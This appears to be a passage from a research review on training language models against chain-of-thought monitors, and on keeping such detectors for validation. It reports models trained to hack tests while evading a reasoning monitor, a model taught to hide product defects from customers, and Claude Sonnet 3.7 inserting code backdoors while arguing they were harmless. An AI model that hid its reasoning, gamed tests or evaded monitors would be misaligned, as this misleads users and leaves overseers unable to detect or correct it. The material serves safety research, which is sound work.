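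The average could also be high even when a few attempts have uninformative reasoning. The researchers therefore cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so that making the most informative reasoning even more informative doesn't increase the reward. In their tests on shortened reasoning, a version that used the plain average did worse in every comparison.

### Discouraging private codes

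The model itself supplies the probabilities, so a code can get the same reward as plain English. A model could write about the weather whenever it was going to cheat and about football whenever it was not. Its reasoning would then predict its behaviour perfectly, but human readers would learn nothing from it.

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the trained model may depart from the starting model *after the same reasoning*. If the starting model does not usually cheat after a remark about the weather, training it to do so uses up the allowance. They measure the departure with the chi-squared divergence. With only two possible outcomes, cheating or not, this would be:

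divergence = (new rate − old rate)² ÷ [old rate × (1 − old rate)]

If the starting model cheats 10% of the time after a given piece of reasoning and the trained model does so 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.16 ÷ 0.09 = 1.78. A rise to 20% gives only 0.11. The researchers' main experiments on concealment used a budget of 0.4, which in this simplified case would allow a rise to about 29%. The constraint therefore limits a new code but does not rule one out. It would also preserve any private code that the starting model already had.

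A limit on the overall rate of cheating would not have the same effect, because the model could keep that rate constant while swapping the meanings of its chains of thought.

Under the constraint, the model can still change which reasoning it writes. Its reasoning can become more informative in two ways, which the researchers call *revelation* and *replacement*. In revelation, the model keeps cheating but says so. In replacement, it writes different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, for instance by working through the problem and then solving it. The reward favours neither, so which one occurs depends on what the starting model can already do.

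### Tests on three models with damaged reasoning

For the most direct test, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to pass a few visible tests on short programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. Of three models trained this way, they chose the one that hacked most.

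They then applied the new training and tested the results on 192 new problems, with four attempts at each. The last two rows below pool the attempts from repeated runs, while the other rows are averages across runs.

| | Before | With the constraint | Without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Recall on hacks | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
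| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 77% | 23% |
| Undetected hacks, as a share of all attempts | 85% | 17% | 5% |

Without the constraint, the model hacked least and the monitor caught the largest share of its hacks. But about 69% of the model's programs were ordinary failures, and more than three-quarters of the monitor's flags were false alarms. With the constraint, nearly half of the programs were correct, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks.

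Hacking fell mainly through replacement. When the researchers had the original, concealing model write code from the trained model's reasoning, it got 47.6% of the programs right, compared with 12.0% from its own reasoning. The trained model got 48.2% right from the same reasoning. Training had therefore changed which reasoning the model wrote but hardly changed how it turned reasoning into code.

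This may have been a favourable case. The earlier training had punished open hacking, so honest solutions were probably easier for the model to reach than announced hacks. The new training also did not reward passing tests, which removed the incentive to hack. Rewarding test results again would restore it.

The method also relied on labels to set the budget. The researchers chose 0.4 because it gave the fewest false positives during training, which they could count only because they knew which attempts were hacks. With a budget of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 14.9% and only 30.4% of programs were correct. A developer who could not reliably identify hacks would have to set the budget another way.

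In the second test, concealment had arisen without any penalty on reasoning. Using a method from Haskins and colleagues, the researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and threatened shutdown if it found signs of concealment. Although none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, the model began to avoid the evidence in its reasoning. For example, it noted that no public advisory existed and concluded that the answer to the customer was "no".

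Before the new training, the model denied known defects in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. Afterwards, the model denied them in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1%. The easier cases might have dropped out, so the researchers also looked only at scenarios that produced denials both before and after training. In those scenarios, the share of denials the monitor caught still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%.

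The unconstrained model did better in this test, disclosing the defect every time. The starting model had learned to deny defects after evasive reasoning, and the constraint tends to preserve such links between reasoning and answer. The constrained results also varied considerably between runs, and denials were less common at step 500 (14.1%) than at the end of training (step 700). Attempts to create the same concealing behaviour in two other open models failed, so the test covers only one model.

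In the third test, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words when answering science questions, which lowered its scores for legibility and coverage, and then tried to restore those scores. At best, the new training recovered 56.3% of the average loss after the longer period of shortening while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. The same model recovered 23.6% of the loss on competition maths, which it had not trained on.

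The recovery figures need some caution. The text gives the shortened model a score of 3.480 out of 4, but a table elsewhere in the paper gives the repaired model 3.465, which would mean no recovery. The two numbers may come from different rounds of grading. The scoring method also does not measure faithfulness, as Emmons and colleagues said.

The researchers also trained models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model would answer safely. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. A probe of the model's activations also improved, so the gain extended beyond the wording. On two of the three sets, the model also gave fewer unsafe answers.

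The evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer more is weaker. When the prompt contained a misleading cue, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly shifted the final answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the uncertainty range for that increase extended down to zero. The chains of thought had also more than doubled in length, which gave them more chances to include such a passage.

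### What the training cannot guarantee

Anwar and colleagues wanted training that would not make a model better at manipulating its reasoning, but they concede that no training objective can guarantee this. A model might learn to write reasoning that looks monitorable while keeping the ability to hide its plans when that is useful. They think leaving monitors out of the training helps, because the model does not learn which monitor it would have to evade.

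They also measured a related ability, controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. The original GPT-OSS-120B did so 3.2% of the time. Shortening its reasoning raised this to 9.1%, partly because there are fewer chances to break a rule in a short text. After the repair it was 8.2% or 9.3%, depending on the budget, so the new training had little effect on controllability.

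A more direct test would be to put the repaired model under pressure from a monitor again. If it relearned concealment much faster than a model that had never concealed anything, it had probably kept the ability to conceal. Anwar and colleagues leave resistance to renewed pressure for future work.

### The case for leaving the signals alone

Some researchers object in principle to training on anything that developers also use to detect misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts makes some thoughts better aligned and others harder to detect. He thinks researchers could solve alignment problems like this one if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they will have neither.

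Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method. This rule would forbid even the training that Anwar and colleagues propose, because it changes the chain of thought directly.

Mowshowitz accepts that a model under light pressure may first learn to stop cheating in order to avoid being caught. Fooling the monitor is harder to learn but earns more reward, so he expects the model to learn it with enough further training. The agent that Baker and colleagues penalised fits this description, since it improved at first and later cheated undetected.

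He also thinks the rule is hard to keep, because even fixing the bugs that a monitor finds applies some selection pressure. Users also like to see the reasoning, which makes companies want it to be presentable. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the text for users, which would leave the original reasoning alone.

OpenAI's 2025 advice against strong pressure was less absolute. The company reported that light pressure could make models more capable and better aligned, and it urged caution mainly because developers would struggle to tell when a model began to hide its intent.

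John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further than any of them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says he objects even to the ordinary practice of rewarding outputs that look good, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would prefer to understand how models represent concepts internally and then write the intended aim directly into the model. Nobody knows how to do this, and the post doubts that it is feasible.

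Experience with a deployed model also supports caution. OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment, which includes training a model on examples of reasoning that apply written safety rules. In a comment on the post, a researcher with access to versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reports that their reasoning had less of the extreme, meaningless repetition seen in the released model. This does not prove that deliberative alignment caused the difference. The commenter complains that developers apply such techniques for everyday product reasons and leave others to show that the techniques are harmful.

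However, avoiding training on a model's reasoning does not make that reasoning trustworthy. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that developers should probably avoid such training, but points out that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its written reasoning.

### The case for using some of them

Neel Nanda argues that all training relies on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, but this does not commit him to using any particular one. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he writes that he does not know whether training on internal signals would do more good than harm in the most advanced models, but he thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. Some things developers care about may be easier to specify from a model's internals than from its behaviour, such as whether it behaved well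 only because it detected that it was being watched.

Nanda also distinguishes between training against a fixed probe and retraining the probe during the run. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a fresh one afterwards to check the result. If they keep retraining it, the model may end up with internal representations that no probe can easily read. Unfortunately, he expects retraining the probe to be the more effective training method.

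*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* comes down tentatively in favour of training on some signals, perhaps many, while keeping others for evaluation. Its best evidence that varied detectors help is an Anthropic experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now several generations old. Anthropic trained the model to insert backdoors into code without alerting a monitor:

| Monitor used in training | What the model did with its reasoning |
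|---|---|
| Saw only the code | Devised more sophisticated backdoors |
| Also saw the reasoning | Argued that the backdoor was harmless |
| Both monitors together | Found no way to use it that helped the backdoors succeed without alerting the second monitor |

Either monitor alone was easy to evade, but using both blocked the easy way around each. The same reasoning applies to Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor had no access to the model's actions. However, the Anthropic result shows only that one model didn't learn to evade both monitors in one training set-up. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might have learned to do so.

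The other main piece of evidence comes from Cundy and Gleave, who found that more accurate lie detectors made models honest instead of evasive. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that training against a detector is more useful when the detector is more robust. But developers have to know how well a detector will hold up during training, and Wong and colleagues found that judges with about the same accuracy before training held up very differently.

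Developers can also respond to detected misbehaviour without penalising it. The post suggests having a judge describe the problem in general terms, deriving a principle from that description, and training the model on examples that reason from the principle. A model can avoid a penalty by hiding what it did, whereas the examples show it what to do instead. The author considers this approach less likely to produce concealment but offers no experiment comparing it with penalties.

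Inoculation prompting, another of the post's suggestions, needs no detector. Developers ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model learns to connect it with the request and not to do it unasked. However, the model may behave badly more often during training.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the post quotes, thinks the danger comes from mixing two kinds of reward. A model rewarded only for its reasoning has little incentive to disguise it, though he expects such models to be less capable. A model rewarded only for results may cheat, but its reasoning usually shows it. When developers reward both good results and clean reasoning, a model can earn both rewards by cheating while keeping its reasoning clean. The method of Anwar and colleagues doesn't mix the two, since it has no reward for results, but developers would probably combine it with other training.

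People disagree most over whether developers must keep at least one detector entirely out of training. Several commenters on the post insist that they must, and one considers the chain of thought the best detector to hold out. The post's author agrees that such a detector is valuable but does not think it is clearly essential. The author observes that parents seldom avoid teaching a child to behave well in some situation just to test whether the rest of the child's upbringing has worked.

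### Training on a detector and validating with it

Developers who keep a detector out of training must still decide what to do when it flags a model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argues that they can safely discard the model and try another training method. In his example of the 100 models, picking one that passed the detector gave a 50% chance of an aligned model, compared with about 10% if developers trained every model to pass.

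He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence to translate. The first person to read it looks up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else.

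The two uses also apply very different amounts of selection. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so a developer has to train 5.6 models on average to get one that passes. Suppose each test covers 1,000 attempts, while a training run has 1,000 steps and uses the detector's verdict on 512 attempts per step, the number DeepSeek used. Suppose also that a new trick for fooling the detector appears by chance once in 100,000 attempts.

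| | Validating finished models | Training on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the detector judges | about 5,600 | 512,000 |
| Times the trick appears by chance | 0.06 | 5 |
| Effect on the model when it appears | none | makes the trick more likely |

The trick will probably never appear in validation, and a single appearance would hardly affect the result of a test with 1,000 attempts. It will almost certainly appear during training, where each success makes the next one more likely, and it can then spread as the hidden hacks did in the five-round illustration.

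Validation can still fail if the detector is poor or aligned models are rare. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several detectors would help if their errors were independent. In his first example, a second detector of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but it would require training about 11 models instead of 5.6.

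His calculation also assumes that each training method succeeds or fails independently, which a reader of the post considered unrealistic. Take the opposite extreme, in which there is a 10% chance that all the methods work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case, so the chance that it is aligned is still 10%. The number of failures then matters a great deal:

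| Models that failed before one passed | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | about 1% |

A developer who reports only that the final model passed leaves out much of the evidence. Real cases fall between the two extremes because research groups share ideas, data and methods.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes his conclusion on different grounds. The odds that a passing model is aligned depend on two things:

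odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test usually makes the second factor smaller, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also make more models aligned. Suppose it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and every model then passes. The test is now useless, but the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% from validation, and needs to train only one. If the share rises only to 20%, validation would have been much better.

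Cost could decide the matter in practice. If training runs cost $10 billion each, as the reply supposes, a company might discard several but not dozens. The reply also argues that training on a test may shape a model's values early on, when the model is too weak to fake a pass, but may later teach it only to fake one. Training on some tests would do harm. For instance, rewarding models for confessing to few mistakes would favour a dishonest model that admits nothing over a mostly aligned one that reports its small errors.

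A developer who trains on the test will see a model that passes whether the share of aligned models has risen to 60% or stayed at 10%. Only a detector not used in training could distinguish these cases, and only if its mistakes differed from those of the detector used in training. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that this condition is hard to meet, since even the judges they had not used in training lost much of their accuracy.
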